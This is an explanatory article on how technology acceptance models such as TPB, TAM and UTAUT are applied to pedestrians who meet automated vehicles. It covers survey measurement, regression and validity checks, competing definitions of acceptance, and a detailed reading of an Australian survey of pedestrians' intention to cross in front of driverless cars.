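# Technology acceptance models applied to pedestrians and automated vehicles

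## The acceptance theories and how surveys test them

Technology acceptance models are psychological theories that predict whether people will take up a new tool. Most came from research on office software in the 1980s and 1990s. Since about 2017, researchers have also applied them to pedestrians who meet automated vehicles (self-driving cars, taxis and shuttles).

An office worker decides whether to use a program, whereas a pedestrian decides whether to step out in front of an approaching car that has nobody at the wheel. She did not choose the car, does not operate it and will not ride in it. Researchers usually study her decision with a questionnaire rather than at the roadside. For instance, Kaye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Getting in the path of the robot*, asked 485 adults living in Australia whether they would cross a road in front of a fully automated vehicle, at a time when no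 such vehicles were available there.

### Driverless cars on the streets in late 2026

The engineering society SAE International maintains a scale of driving automation that runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5. At Level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 car needs no such person within the area and conditions it was designed for, such as one mapped part of a city in reasonable weather. A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere and in any conditions a human driver could manage.

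A fully automated vehicle drives itself with no human driver. Survey researchers usually mean Level 5, while the driverless taxis now in service are Level 4. The older literature is inconsistent on this point. Kaye and colleagues excluded Level 4 from their study because, they said, a human and the system share control at that level, but a Level 4 taxi can operate with nobody in the driver's seat. Such taxis still get some human help remotely. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff assisted its cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per hundred rides.

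Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest American robotaxi operator. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026 brought the service to 14 cities. Waymo counts 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, and in November a spokesperson said it was providing over half a million trips a week, according to FutureSearch. Hubbard's analysis of the Californian regulator's data shows 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars had no rider for nearly half the miles they drove there in the third quarter, so a pedestrian in San Francisco or Los Angeles may face a car with nobody in it.

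Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had reached 30 cities by October 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*, an article on Baidu's quarterly results. The count appears to include places where Baidu is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong. Its competitor Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, according to the company's stock-exchange filing *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), and began driverless trips for invited passengers in Zagreb that month. China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months after about a hundred vehicles went out of control in Wuhan, and restored it by July 2026, according to San Vicente (2026) in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*.

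### The theory of planned behaviour

The theory of planned behaviour (TPB) was never specific to technology. The social psychologist Icek Ajzen meant it for any behaviour that people decide on, and the evidence he drew on ranged from smoking marijuana to voting. At its centre stands intention, which Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, described as an indication of how hard people are willing to try. Three things determine it:

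- Attitude is how favourably or unfavourably the person evaluates the behaviour.
- Subjective norm is the social pressure the person perceives to perform it or not. Questionnaires usually ask whether people who matter to the respondent would approve.
- Perceived behavioural control is how easy or difficult the person expects the behaviour to be, given past experience and the obstacles ahead.

An earlier version, the theory of reasoned action, had only attitude and subjective norm. Ajzen added control because many behaviours also require skill, money, time or other people's cooperation. As a regression equation, the theory reads:

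I = b₀ + b₁A + b₂SN + b₃PBC + e

Here I is intention, A is attitude, SN is subjective norm and PBC is perceived behavioural control. The weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ express how strongly attitude, subjective norm and perceived behavioural control each count towards intention, b₀ is a constant, and e is the part of intention that the three do not explain. Ajzen expected the weights to vary between behaviours and situations, so that in some applications only attitude would matter and in others all three would.

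Perceived behavioural control has a second arrow, which runs straight to the behaviour itself:

B = c₀ + c₁I + c₂PBC + e

Ajzen gives the example of two people who intend equally strongly to learn to ski. The one who feels confident of mastering it is more likely to persevere, so confidence improves the prediction even when intention is the same. Newcastle University's *Theory of planned behaviour* explains that in later versions of the theory, control changes how strongly intention leads to behaviour. The review also quotes Ajzen's clarification that control here means control over performing the behaviour, not over its outcome. For example, a pedestrian may feel able to walk across the road and still doubt that the car will stop.

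Ajzen also required researchers to measure intention and control for exactly the behaviour they want to predict, in the context where it will happen. To predict donations to the Red Cross, for example, they must ask about donating money to the Red Cross, not about donating in general or helping the Red Cross. By that standard, intending to cross in front of an automated vehicle is different from intending to share the streets with such vehicles, so a survey on one is weak evidence about the other.

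### The technology acceptance model

Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model (TAM) in his 1986 doctoral thesis to predict whether people would use a computer system. He published scales for it in 1989, having tested them on users of programs such as electronic mail and a file editor. According to Kaye and colleagues, Davis defined perceived usefulness as the extent to which a person believes that using a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use as the extent to which they believe that using it would be free of effort.

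Perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use both influence the intention to use the system. Ease of use also influences usefulness, because when two programs do the same job, the one that takes less effort leaves more time for the work and is to that extent more useful. Ease of use therefore affects intention both directly and through usefulness. Davis's early version also placed attitude between the two beliefs and intention, but later versions usually omit it.

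TAM is simpler than TPB because it leaves out other people's opinions and obstacles outside the system itself. Its advantage is that the same few questions fit almost any program. They fit less well when the technology is not a tool that the respondent uses, because the definitions of perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use both contain the word "using".

### UTAUT and its successor

By the late 1990s, researchers had several overlapping models to choose from. In 2003, Viswanath Venkatesh, Michael Morris, Gordon Davis and Fred Davis compared eight of them, including TPB and TAM, among employees who were getting new software at work. They merged the models into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which has four predictors and four moderators. A moderator is a characteristic that makes a predictor's effect stronger or weaker.

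| Predictor | Meaning | Acts on | Moderators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The technology will help me do my job better | Intention | Age, gender |
| Effort expectancy | The technology will be easy to use | Intention | Age, gender, experience |
| Social influence | People important to me think I should use it | Intention | Age, gender, experience, voluntariness |
| Facilitating conditions | I have the support and equipment I need to use it | Use itself | Age, experience |

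Performance expectancy is close to TAM's usefulness, effort expectancy to its ease of use, and social influence to TPB's subjective norm. Kaye and colleagues even measured subjective norm and social influence with the same questions. Facilitating conditions partly overlap with perceived behavioural control, but they concern help and resources more than confidence.

The moderators come from research on workplace technology. Voluntariness is how free people feel to decline the technology, and Venkatesh and his co-authors found that colleagues' and managers' opinions affected intention only where use was mandatory. Experience is the time a person has spent with the system, and social influence and effort expectancy both mattered less as experience grew. Most surveys about automated vehicles cannot include experience because their respondents have none.

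In 2012 Venkatesh, James Thong and Xin Xu revised the theory for consumers, studying mobile internet users in Hong Kong. The revision, UTAUT2, adds three predictors. The most important for vehicles is hedonic motivation, the fun or pleasure of using a technology. The others are price value, which weighs a technology's benefits against its cost, and habit. UTAUT2 also adds a direct effect of facilitating conditions on intention and drops voluntariness, because consumers choose for themselves whether to use a technology. Pedestrian researchers have reworded many of these constructs to refer to crossing a road or walking near an automated vehicle.

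### From answers to scores

All of these theories are about constructs, which are beliefs and attitudes that nobody can observe directly. Researchers therefore ask several questions, called items, about each construct and treat the answers as imperfect signs of it. Items are usually statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For attitude, researchers often use pairs of opposite words instead, and respondents mark a point between, for example, "unsafe" and "safe".

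An invented example shows the steps. A researcher wants to measure perceived behavioural control over crossing in front of a driverless taxi and writes three items:

1. I would be able to cross in front of this car.
2. Whether I cross or wait is up to me.
3. Crossing in front of this car would be easy for me.

She adds a statement about intention ("I would cross in front of this car") and tries the questionnaire on five people.

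| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Control (average) | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ella | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each person's control score is the average of the three answers. If an item is worded in the opposite direction, the researcher first reverses its scale, so that a 7 becomes a 1. Kaye and colleagues did this with the statement "In general, I am hesitant to try out new technologies", one of four items on openness to new technology.

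Averaging makes sense only if the items agree with one another, and the usual check is Cronbach's alpha. With k items, it is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the summed score)

Variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. If the items rise and fall together across people, the variance of the summed score is much larger than the item variances added together, and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is near 0. In the example, the item variances of 2.5, 4 and 3 add up to 9.5, and the variance of the summed score is 22.5. Alpha is therefore 1.5 × (1 − 9.5/22.5), or 0.87. Researchers conventionally accept an alpha of about 0.7 or higher.

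A high alpha does not by itself show that a scale is good. Three near-copies of one question will have an excellent alpha, and so may three items that agree with each other but measure something other than control. Alpha also tends to rise with the number of items. For constructs with only two items, researchers often report the correlation between them instead, a number from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation. Consistency between items can't be checked for a construct with only one.

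### From scores to a test of the theory

Regression comes next: the researcher looks for the weights that best predict intention from the constructs. For the five respondents, with control as the only predictor, the best line is

intention = 0.8 + 0.8 × control

The line predicts an intention of 5.6 for Ana, whose control score is 6, and she answered 6. It predicts 3.2 for Dev, who answered 2. Explained variance, or R², measures how good such predictions are overall. The squared distances between the five intention answers and their average of 4 add up to 10, while the squared distances between the answers and the line add up to 3.6. The difference is 6.4, so R² is 6.4 divided by 10, or 0.64, and researchers would write that control explains 64% of the variance in intention. Five people are far too few to generalize from.

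Suppose the researcher now surveys 300 people and measures attitude and subjective norm as well, and regression yields

intention = 0.4 + 0.2 × attitude + 0.2 × norm + 0.5 × control

with an R² of 0.45. Someone who scores 5 on attitude, 3 on norm and 6 on control has a predicted intention of 5. The weight of 0.5 means that of two people with the same attitude and norm scores, the one who is a point higher on control will on average be half a point higher on intention. Researchers often convert the weights to a common unit, the standard deviation, so that readers can compare constructs with different spreads. They call a weight statistically significant when a weight at least that large would turn up in fewer than 5% of samples if the true one were zero.

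The regression weights and R² values in this literature are easy to misread. When predictors overlap, each weight reflects only what that predictor adds to the others. If people with a favourable attitude also nearly always feel in control, attitude may get a weight near zero even though it correlates strongly with intention on its own. A predictor that is not significant in a regression may therefore still be related to intention. R² reflects the questionnaire as well as the theory, because the same person answers the items on attitude and intention within minutes and on the same scale, and a habit of ticking high or low numbers raises every correlation.

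Many studies run the regression in steps. Kaye and colleagues first entered a theory's own constructs, then added age, gender, education, time spent walking and openness to new technology to see whether R² rose. An increase means that the added variables explain variance that the theory's constructs do not. To test whether a variable is a moderator, for instance whether age changes the weight of effort expectancy, researchers add the product of the two scores as a further predictor.

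Before the items are averaged, factor analysis groups those whose scores rise and fall together into clusters. It gives each item a loading on each cluster, which is roughly the item's correlation with that cluster. If the researcher adds three items on effort expectancy, such as "Dealing with driverless taxis would be easy for me", she expects two clusters. But her third control item also contains the word "easy", so it may well load on both. The theories make this overlap likely, because Ajzen defined control partly as ease and Davis made ease a separate construct.

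The Fornell-Larcker check, which Claes Fornell and David Larcker published in 1981, tests whether survey items measure two distinct constructs, a property called discriminant validity. For each construct, the researcher squares the loadings of its items and averages them to get the average variance extracted, the share of the items' variance that the construct accounts for. If the control items load at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.60, and if the effort expectancy items load at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.59. Each figure must exceed the squared correlation between the two constructs. With a correlation of 0.6, the square is 0.36 and the constructs pass. With a correlation of 0.85, the square is 0.72 and they fail, because control shares more variance with effort expectancy than with its own items. Without discriminant validity, a finding that control matters and effort does not is close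 to arbitrary.

A structural equation model combines factor analysis, which links items to constructs, with regression, which links constructs to one another, and estimates all the links at once. It suits TAM, where one predictor affects another. If ease of use has a path of 0.5 to usefulness and a direct path of 0.2 to intention, and usefulness has a path of 0.6 to intention, then the total effect of ease of use on intention is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.5. A plain regression of intention on both predictors would show only the direct effect of 0.2. After estimating the model, researchers check how closely the correlations it implies match those in the data.

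In *Measuring Behavioural Intention to Accept Autonomous Vehicles*, Seuwou (2019) developed a model of acceptance among potential users from a survey of 408 people and interviews with experts in psychology, sociology and computer science. He then tested it on 482 more respondents with factor analysis and structural equations. The resulting model adds self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability), perceived safety, trust, anxiety and legal regulation to UTAUT2. Such extensions are common, but a good fit does not prove that a model has the direction of cause right. When respondents answer all the questions in one sitting, a model in which trust leads to intention may fit no better than one in which intending to ride leads people to express trust.

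Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same construct in the same way in each group. Researchers test this by checking whether the loadings match across groups and whether people at the same level of the construct typically give the same answers. For example, when rating "Dealing with this car would be easy for me", drivers may think of switches and screens, while pedestrians may think of guessing whether the car will stop. In that case, the difference between their average scores can't be used to tell which group finds automated vehicles easier to deal with.

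## What acceptance means for someone who does not use the vehicle

In research on driving, acceptance usually means the intention to use something. Adell (2009), in *Driver Experience and Acceptance of Driver Support Systems*, defined it as the degree to which a person intends to use a system and, once it is available, "to incorporate the system in his/her driving". Adell was studying a device that helps drivers keep to the speed limit, in road trials in Sweden, Hungary and Spain. The definition suits such a device because drivers' approval of it saves no lives unless they also use it.

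Researchers studying pedestrians have borrowed the definition of acceptance as willingness to use a system, although pedestrians do not use the vehicle. Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) cite Adell for this definition in *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*. But the statement they put to 136 people in Germany in 2023 was "I plan to share the road with automated vehicles in the future", adapted from "I plan to buy a conditionally automated car once it is available". People can decide whether to buy a car, but whether they share the road with automated vehicles depends mostly on whether a company brings the vehicles to their town. Adell, Varhelyi and Nilsson (2014) had already complained that many researchers claim to have measured acceptance but few have defined it.

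### What researchers measure instead of use

Crossing intention is the narrowest substitute. Kaye and colleagues measured it with "I intend to cross roads in front of fully AVs" and the same sentence with "plan" instead of "intend". Answers to the two items correlated at 0.93, so they measure nearly the same thing. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, surveyed 212 people online, most of whom had little experience of such cars. They define crossing intention as a pedestrian's future willingness, ability and feeling towards crossing in front of a Level 5 vehicle. Including ability is awkward because TPB treats it as part of perceived behavioural control, which is supposed to predict intention. If ability is also part of intention, some of the correlation between the two comes from the definition.

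Intention to share the road with automated vehicles is a broader measure than intention to cross in front of one. In *Sharing roads with automated vehicles*, Li, Kaye and colleagues asked drivers, cyclists and pedestrians about it, which would be hard to do with a question about crossing on foot. Nordhoff and colleagues prefer it because many pedestrians will meet these vehicles without ever crossing in front of one. It is also vaguer, since "sharing the road" can mean walking along the pavement while a robotaxi passes.

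A third option is to study approval instead of intention. Abrams, Dautzenberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Reflection on Technology Acceptance Models*, argued that models built on usefulness, ease of use and intention to use are poorly suited to delivery robots, because people on the pavement meet the robots without planning to. They proposed the term "existence acceptance" and explored a model of it with 185 online respondents. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, describe existence acceptance as passive approval of a robot's presence in a shared space.

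Zeng and colleagues measured existence acceptance with a single question, which asked respondents whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.74 among 176 people in Germany and 5.44 among 169 in Japan. Japanese respondents expected more physical threat from the robot (3.27 against 2.52), yet their approval was only slightly lower. Approval may have been easy to give because the robot in the picture was about a metre tall and moved at less than a metre per second, whereas a car is larger and faster.

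Motamedi and colleagues measure something very like existence acceptance for cars, but they call it attitude. They ask whether Level 5 vehicles are a good idea, would improve the transport system and would make roads safer. In their model, this attitude is one of the causes of crossing intention. Kaye and colleagues also measure attitude, but toward crossing in the presence of the cars, which respondents rated as pleasant or unpleasant, safe or unsafe. "Attitude predicts acceptance" can therefore mean either that people who like the cars intend to cross, or that people who expect crossing to be pleasant intend to cross. And if approval of the cars is itself acceptance, as Abrams and colleagues' idea implies, then Motamedi and colleagues' model treats acceptance as a predictor of crossing intention, not as the outcome.

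Finally, acceptance could refer to how people behave toward the vehicles in situations other than crossing, such as walking another way to avoid them or getting in their way on purpose.

### Avoiding and obstructing the cars

For *Acceptance towards automated vehicles in urban traffic* (2025), researchers at Technische Universität Dresden surveyed 1,995 Munich residents about the possible arrival of automated vehicles in city traffic. They measured acceptance as general attitude towards the vehicles in urban traffic and as intentions to cross in front of them, avoid them and sabotage them. The sample is large for this field, about four times the size of Kaye and colleagues', but it comes from one city, and respondents were predicting how they would react.

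The researchers sorted the possible predictors into four groups: what respondents expected of a direct encounter with a vehicle, how they thought the vehicles would generally treat pedestrians in future (termed "traffic climate"), effects on urban traffic as a whole, and respondents' own characteristics. Together these accurately predicted attitude and the intentions to cross and to avoid. Expectations about the direct encounter were the strongest predictors, but the wider considerations also mattered.

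The predictors did not work well for sabotage. One possible reason is that if nearly everybody ticks "strongly disagree", there is little variation for any predictor to explain. People may also be reluctant to admit to such plans, or the researchers may not have asked about the relevant motives.

Harkin's Dresden dissertation on Level 4 vehicles, *Acceptance of Vulnerable Road Users towards Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, combines focus groups with separate surveys of pedestrians and regular cyclists. Cyclists' intentions to sabotage the vehicles were more closely associated with worries about the environment and data privacy, and with the traffic climate they expected, than with how they thought an encounter would go. This suggests that a cyclist could find the vehicles safe and easy to understand and still want to block them. Across the surveys, expectations about the encounter were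 the main factor in intentions tied to a situation, such as crossing, while broader judgements mattered more for general or hostile intentions. If these outcomes have different causes, researchers can't use one as a stand-in for the others.

People may also judge obstruction more leniently when the victim is a machine. Liu, Zhai and Li (2022), in *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, showed 956 people a video filmed from inside a car while the car in front repeatedly braked hard. They told some participants that the car they were watching from was automated and others that it had a human driver. Some participants rated the braking itself, and others rated the braking "toward" the automated car or the human driver. All rated how acceptable, risky and immoral it was, and how angry and disgusted it made them, on scales from 1 to 10.

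When the questions named the victim, participants judged a driver's aggressive braking more acceptable, less risky and less immoral if the victim was an automated car, and they felt less negative about it. When the questions left the victim out, there was no difference. Believing that the car was automated therefore mattered only if people had it in mind as they judged. The experiment measured how onlookers see aggression by drivers, so it is only indirect evidence about pedestrians, who risk their own bodies when they walk out in front of a car in a way that a braking driver does not.

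In an earlier survey of drivers, approval of automated cars was only weakly related to willingness to obstruct them. *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?* (2020) presented eleven traffic scenarios to 495 people in China and 503 in South Korea. In one, respondents were stuck behind a slow car and said how likely they were to overtake it on the wrong side. Respondents were more willing to bully automated cars than human drivers. Liu (2022), in *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*, a talk on this series of studies, gives the correlation between the intention to bully automated cars and attitude towards them as −0.087, which means attitude accounts for less than 1% of the variance in intention. The correlation was not significant in South Korea alone.

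Liu's explanation is that a general attitude towards a thing poorly predicts specific behaviour towards it. This illustrates why Ajzen requires researchers to measure attitude and intention for the same behaviour. It also means that many people who approve of automated cars would be willing to take advantage of them. However, drivers do not treat automated cars differently in every way. Liu reports that in a later experiment, drivers were about as willing to be courteous and patient with automated cars as with ordinary ones.

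### Three hard cases

The definitions can classify the same pedestrian very differently, as three invented examples show. Ruth is glad that her city has robotaxis and thinks they drive better than people do, but she never steps in front of a moving car of any kind. Tom walks out wherever he likes because he knows the car has to stop. Mina dislikes the cars and would vote to remove them, but the only route from her flat to her workplace is along a road they use.

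| | Crossing intention | Road-sharing intention | Approval | Intention to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Low | High | High | Low |
| Tom | High | High | Unknown | Low |
| Mina | High | High | Low | Low |

If acceptance means intending to cross, Tom and Mina accept the cars and Ruth does not, which seems backwards for Ruth and Mina. If it means intending to share the road, all three accept them, but Mina's agreement with "I plan to share the road with automated vehicles" only predicts her walk to work and expresses no support. Measuring approval classifies Ruth and Mina correctly but can't identify Tom, who may like the cars very much because they stop for him. The avoidance question also misclassifies Mina, who scores low because she has no alternative, while a neighbour who minds the cars less but can walk down a quiet street may score higher.

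Ruth is probably closer to the typical respondent than Tom is. In Nordhoff and colleagues' survey, the average answer was 4.74 out of 7 on planning to share the road with automated vehicles and 1.90 on intentionally stepping into the road in front of one.

The right definition of acceptance depends on the research question. A city that wants to know whether residents will tolerate a robotaxi service should ask about approval, and an engineer who wants to know how often people will walk in front of the cars should ask about crossing. Researchers go wrong when they measure crossing and draw conclusions about tolerance.

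### Why a higher crossing score is not plainly better

Kaye and colleagues state that higher scores on all their measures indicate greater acceptance. But a high score for intention to cross in front of an automated car may come from a person who has good reason to trust the car, one who trusts it too much, or one who has noticed that it always gives way and plans to take advantage of that. These differences matter more for crossing than for using a word processor, because nobody gets hurt by using a word processor too readily.

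The survey item "I intend to cross roads in front of fully AVs" does not specify whether there is a zebra crossing, how far away the car is or how fast it is going. Kaye and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a zebra crossing and a larger gap made people more willing to cross. One respondent may picture a car slowing down for a zebra crossing and another a dash through moving traffic, yet both may tick 6 on the response scale.

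Another reason the score cannot reveal overconfidence is that the questionnaire does not measure the true chance that the car will stop. A pedestrian is overconfident if she overestimates that chance, but her answers depend only on her estimate and the minimum chance she requires before stepping out. Suppose she requires 99.9% and believes the chance is 99.99%. If she is right, stepping out meets her own standard. If the true chance is 99%, she is running ten times the risk she is willing to run, but her score is the same.

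In their review of earlier work, Motamedi and colleagues warn that pedestrians who assume the car will always stop may cross without clear signs that it is giving way. The assumption seems to be common. Nordhoff and colleagues' respondents averaged 5.51 out of 7 on expecting the vehicle to stop when they want to cross. The same researchers also interviewed pedestrians in American cities with driverless cars, and attributed risky crossings there to too much trust. But someone who exploits a car that reliably stops does not trust it too much, because his belief that it will stop is accurate. He does, however, delay the passengers and the traffic behind.

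Asking pedestrians the same question about a human-driven car, in the same place and at the same speed, helps separate trust in automation from a general willingness to cross. Someone who answers 6 for both cars is a bold pedestrian, while someone who answers 6 for the automated car and 2 for the other is relying on the automation. A researcher would still need to know how the automated car behaves to judge whether that is wise. The difference matters for public education, which Kaye and colleagues advise should take account of pedestrians' confidence in their ability to cross and the views of people important to them. A campaign to raise confidence makes sense if low confidence keeps people from crossing safely, but it could get people hurt if they already overrate the cars.

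### Voluntariness when nobody asked

An office worker whose manager lets her choose whether to use a program can decline it by not opening it, so her use is voluntary in UTAUT's terms. Harkin calls pedestrians' exposure to automated vehicles largely unavoidable, which is true for anyone who has to walk in a city where a company runs them. But pedestrians still decide whether to step off the kerb in front of one. Kaye and colleagues include this choice in their measure of perceived behavioural control, with the item "It's mostly up to me whether or not I will cross".

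Pedestrians can't refuse the presence of the cars, but crossing is mostly voluntary. UTAUT therefore makes no clear prediction, because it holds that social influence affects intention only where use is mandatory. Other people's opinions should affect a pedestrian's intention to cross if this condition applies to the presence of the cars, but not if it applies to the crossing. Either result would fit the theory on one of these readings, so a researcher has to choose between them before looking at the data. Kaye and colleagues did not test voluntariness.

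Compulsion also changes what low acceptance looks like. Where use is optional, people who reject a program stop using it, and usage falls. A pedestrian who rejects the cars still shares the street with them, but she can take a detour, walk less, complain to the city or stand in the way. That is the best argument for the Dresden researchers' choice of outcomes, because avoidance and sabotage are the closest a pedestrian can get to not using the technology. Avoidance also burdens her in a way that declining a program seldom burdens a user. If many people cross calmly but others have given up walking, a survey of those still on the pavement could make the city look very accepting.

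### The argument for transfer

Researchers tried the user models on pedestrians because the models had worked on users. Kaye and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Buckley and others in which TPB explained 46% of the variance in drivers' intentions to use a Level 3 car. They also cite their own earlier study in Australia, France and Sweden, in which TPB explained between 58% and 74% of the variance for Level 4. The claim that the same models explain why pedestrians accept automated vehicles depends on four further premises, which few authors state.

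1. The outcome is comparable. Intending to cross in front of a vehicle, or to share the road with it, stands to the pedestrian's acceptance as intending to use it stands to the user's. Evidence against this would be a high score among people who disapprove of the cars or mean to exploit them, or a low one among people who welcome them, in numbers too large to dismiss as odd cases.
2. The constructs keep their meaning. After rewording, the items on usefulness or ease still measure the belief that they measured in users. This fails if the items group differently in factor analysis, if tests of measurement invariance between users and pedestrians fail, or if pedestrians, asked to explain their answers, turn out to have been thinking of something else.
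3. The same beliefs drive the outcome. The premise is false if a construct that matters a great deal to users adds nothing for pedestrians, or if a belief that the user models leave out, such as whether the car has seen the pedestrian, predicts better than the ones they include. An equal R² would not rescue it, since two groups can have 46% of their variance explained by quite different predictors.
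4. Stated intention predicts conduct. To refute this, researchers would have to follow people to streets where driverless cars run and find that those who said they would cross do so no more often than those who said they would not, or that a few real encounters make the earlier answers worthless.

Which premises matter most depends on what the model is used for. A traffic engineer who only wants to forecast how many people will cross doesn't need crossing to count as acceptance, because the forecast is useful either way. A city council that wants to know whether residents will tolerate the cars does need that premise, but it can accept a weaker link between intention and crossing.

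TPB was never specific to technology, so crossing a road is an ordinary application of it and its constructs need little rewording. The second premise is much harder to meet for TAM and UTAUT, because they are about using a system.

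## Three theories tested on the same pedestrians

Kaye and colleagues asked the same 485 people questions from TPB, TAM and UTAUT to see which theory best predicts whether pedestrians will cross in front of a fully automated vehicle. Differences between the theories' results therefore can't come from differences between samples.

Kaye and colleagues recruited respondents through the market research firm Dynata, social media and Queensland University of Technology mailing lists, offering course credit or a chance to win one of ten $50 shopping vouchers. Their 2021 paper does not say when the fieldwork took place. Respondents were between 18 and 85 years old, 51.5% were female, and 91% had heard the term "automated vehicle". Kaye and colleagues warn that the ages do not match those of the Australian population, and they did not ask what respondents knew about automated vehicles or whether they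 had ever encountered one.

### The questions

Most of the items come from studies of drivers, reworded to refer to crossing a road. The table shortens some of them. The last column gives the correlation between each construct's two items.

| Construct | Theory | What respondents rated | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | TPB | Crossing in the presence of the cars, on four word pairs such as unsafe/safe | Not reported |
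| Perceived behavioural control | TPB | I am confident I will be able to cross; it is mostly up to me whether I cross | 0.29 |
| Subjective norm | TPB, UTAUT | People who influence me would think I should cross; people important to me have a positive attitude towards the cars | 0.44 |
| Perceived usefulness | TAM | "Sharing roads with fully AVs would improve my walking performance" | One item |
| Perceived ease of use | TAM | Interacting with the cars would be clear and understandable; it would be difficult (reversed) | 0.54 |
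| Performance expectancy | UTAUT | Crossing in front of the cars would help me react faster to unsafe conditions; it would lower my risk of an accident | 0.70 |
| Effort expectancy | UTAUT | Learning to interact with the cars would be easy; crossing in front of them would be difficult (reversed) | 0.55 |
| Intention | All three | I intend to cross in front of the cars; I plan to | 0.93 |

On average, respondents felt fairly able to cross (5.01 out of 7 for control) and were close to neutral about whether they would cross (4.26 for intention). They slightly doubted that people who matter to them would approve (3.53).

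### What the regressions found

TPB explained 46.4% of the variance in intention, UTAUT 43.6% and TAM 36.0%. The abstract gives 43% for UTAUT and 35% for TAM. In the next table, the standardised weight is a predictor's weight when the theory's other predictors are also in the regression. The unique share is how far R² would fall if that predictor alone were removed. The last column is the share of the variance that the predictor would explain by itself, which is its squared correlation with intention.

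| Theory | Predictor | Standardised weight | Unique share | Share by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPB | Control | 0.388 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| TPB | Norm | 0.317 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| TPB | Attitude | 0.133 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| UTAUT | Norm | 0.338 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| UTAUT | Effort expectancy | 0.338 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| UTAUT | Performance expectancy | 0.116 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| TAM | Ease of use | 0.390 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
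| TAM | Usefulness | 0.279 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The unstandardized weight of control in the TPB regression is 0.54. If Priya and Sam give the same answers on attitude and norm, but Priya scores 6 on control and Sam scores 5, the model predicts that Priya's intention will be 0.54 points higher than Sam's. The weight of attitude is only 0.14, so Sam would have to score nearly four points higher than Priya on attitude to make up the difference. These weights describe differences between people, so they don't show that giving Sam more confidence would make him more willing to cross.

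An R² of 46% also leaves large prediction errors. Intention scores have a standard deviation of 1.79, so guessing the average for every respondent would typically miss by about 1.8 points on the seven-point scale. The TPB regression typically misses by about 1.3 points, and the TAM regression by about 1.4.

The unique shares of the TPB predictors add up to 0.19, out of an R² of 0.464. The remaining 0.27, more than half of the explained variance, is shared between the predictors and cannot be credited to any one of them. Attitude would explain 21% of the variance by itself but adds only 1% to the other two predictors, so its small weight does not mean that it hardly matters. The same caution applies to the weights in UTAUT and TAM, where the shared part is also more than half.

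### Age, innovativeness and walking

In the second step, Kaye and colleagues added five background variables, including age and personal innovativeness (openness to new technology). These raised R² significantly only for TAM, by 2.2 percentage points, and only age had a significant weight in that model. Each additional year of age was associated with 0.014 points lower intention, so predicted intention is 0.7 points lower for a 70-year-old than for a 20-year-old who gives the same answers on usefulness and ease of use.

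Tested individually, age passes the usual 5% threshold in both the TPB and UTAUT regressions (p = 0.017 and p = 0.041), with weights a little over half as large as in TAM. According to the abstract, age was not significant alongside the TPB and UTAUT constructs, which is correct if one first tests whether the five variables together improve the model, since they did not. One likely reason for the larger weight in TAM is that older respondents scored lower on norm, which TAM does not include, and about the same on ease of use. Age in TAM therefore partly reflects the effect of norm.

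Age may matter more for what people do. In a simulation experiment that Kaye and colleagues cite, participants aged 18 to 40 crossed in front of an approaching automated vehicle nearly twice as often as those over 40.

Personal innovativeness correlates with intention at 0.29, but its weight is close to zero in all three regressions. People who like new technology also scored higher on every construct, so innovativeness adds almost nothing once those scores are known. Time spent walking on roads had almost no correlation with intention, even by itself (−0.03).

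### How good the measurements were

Perceived behavioural control is the strongest predictor in the TPB regression, but also the worst measured. Its two items have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.45, calculated as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between them and the items are assumed to have similar spread. Kaye and colleagues removed one of the three norm items, a double negative about people who are *not* important to the respondent, because the three had an alpha of only 0.44. They kept both control items, which are hardly more consistent.

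The two control items also measure different things, confidence in being able to cross and who decides. Their average correlates with intention at 0.59, which is possible only if at least one of them correlates with intention at 0.47 or more. So at least one control item correlates more strongly with intention than with the other control item. This is most likely the confidence item, which ends with the same words as both intention items ("to cross roads in front of fully AVs"). Some of the weight of control may therefore come from respondents reading similar sentences in the same way. However, Kaye and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study consistent with their result, in which 55 participants were more willing to cross in front of an automated shuttle if they felt more in control.

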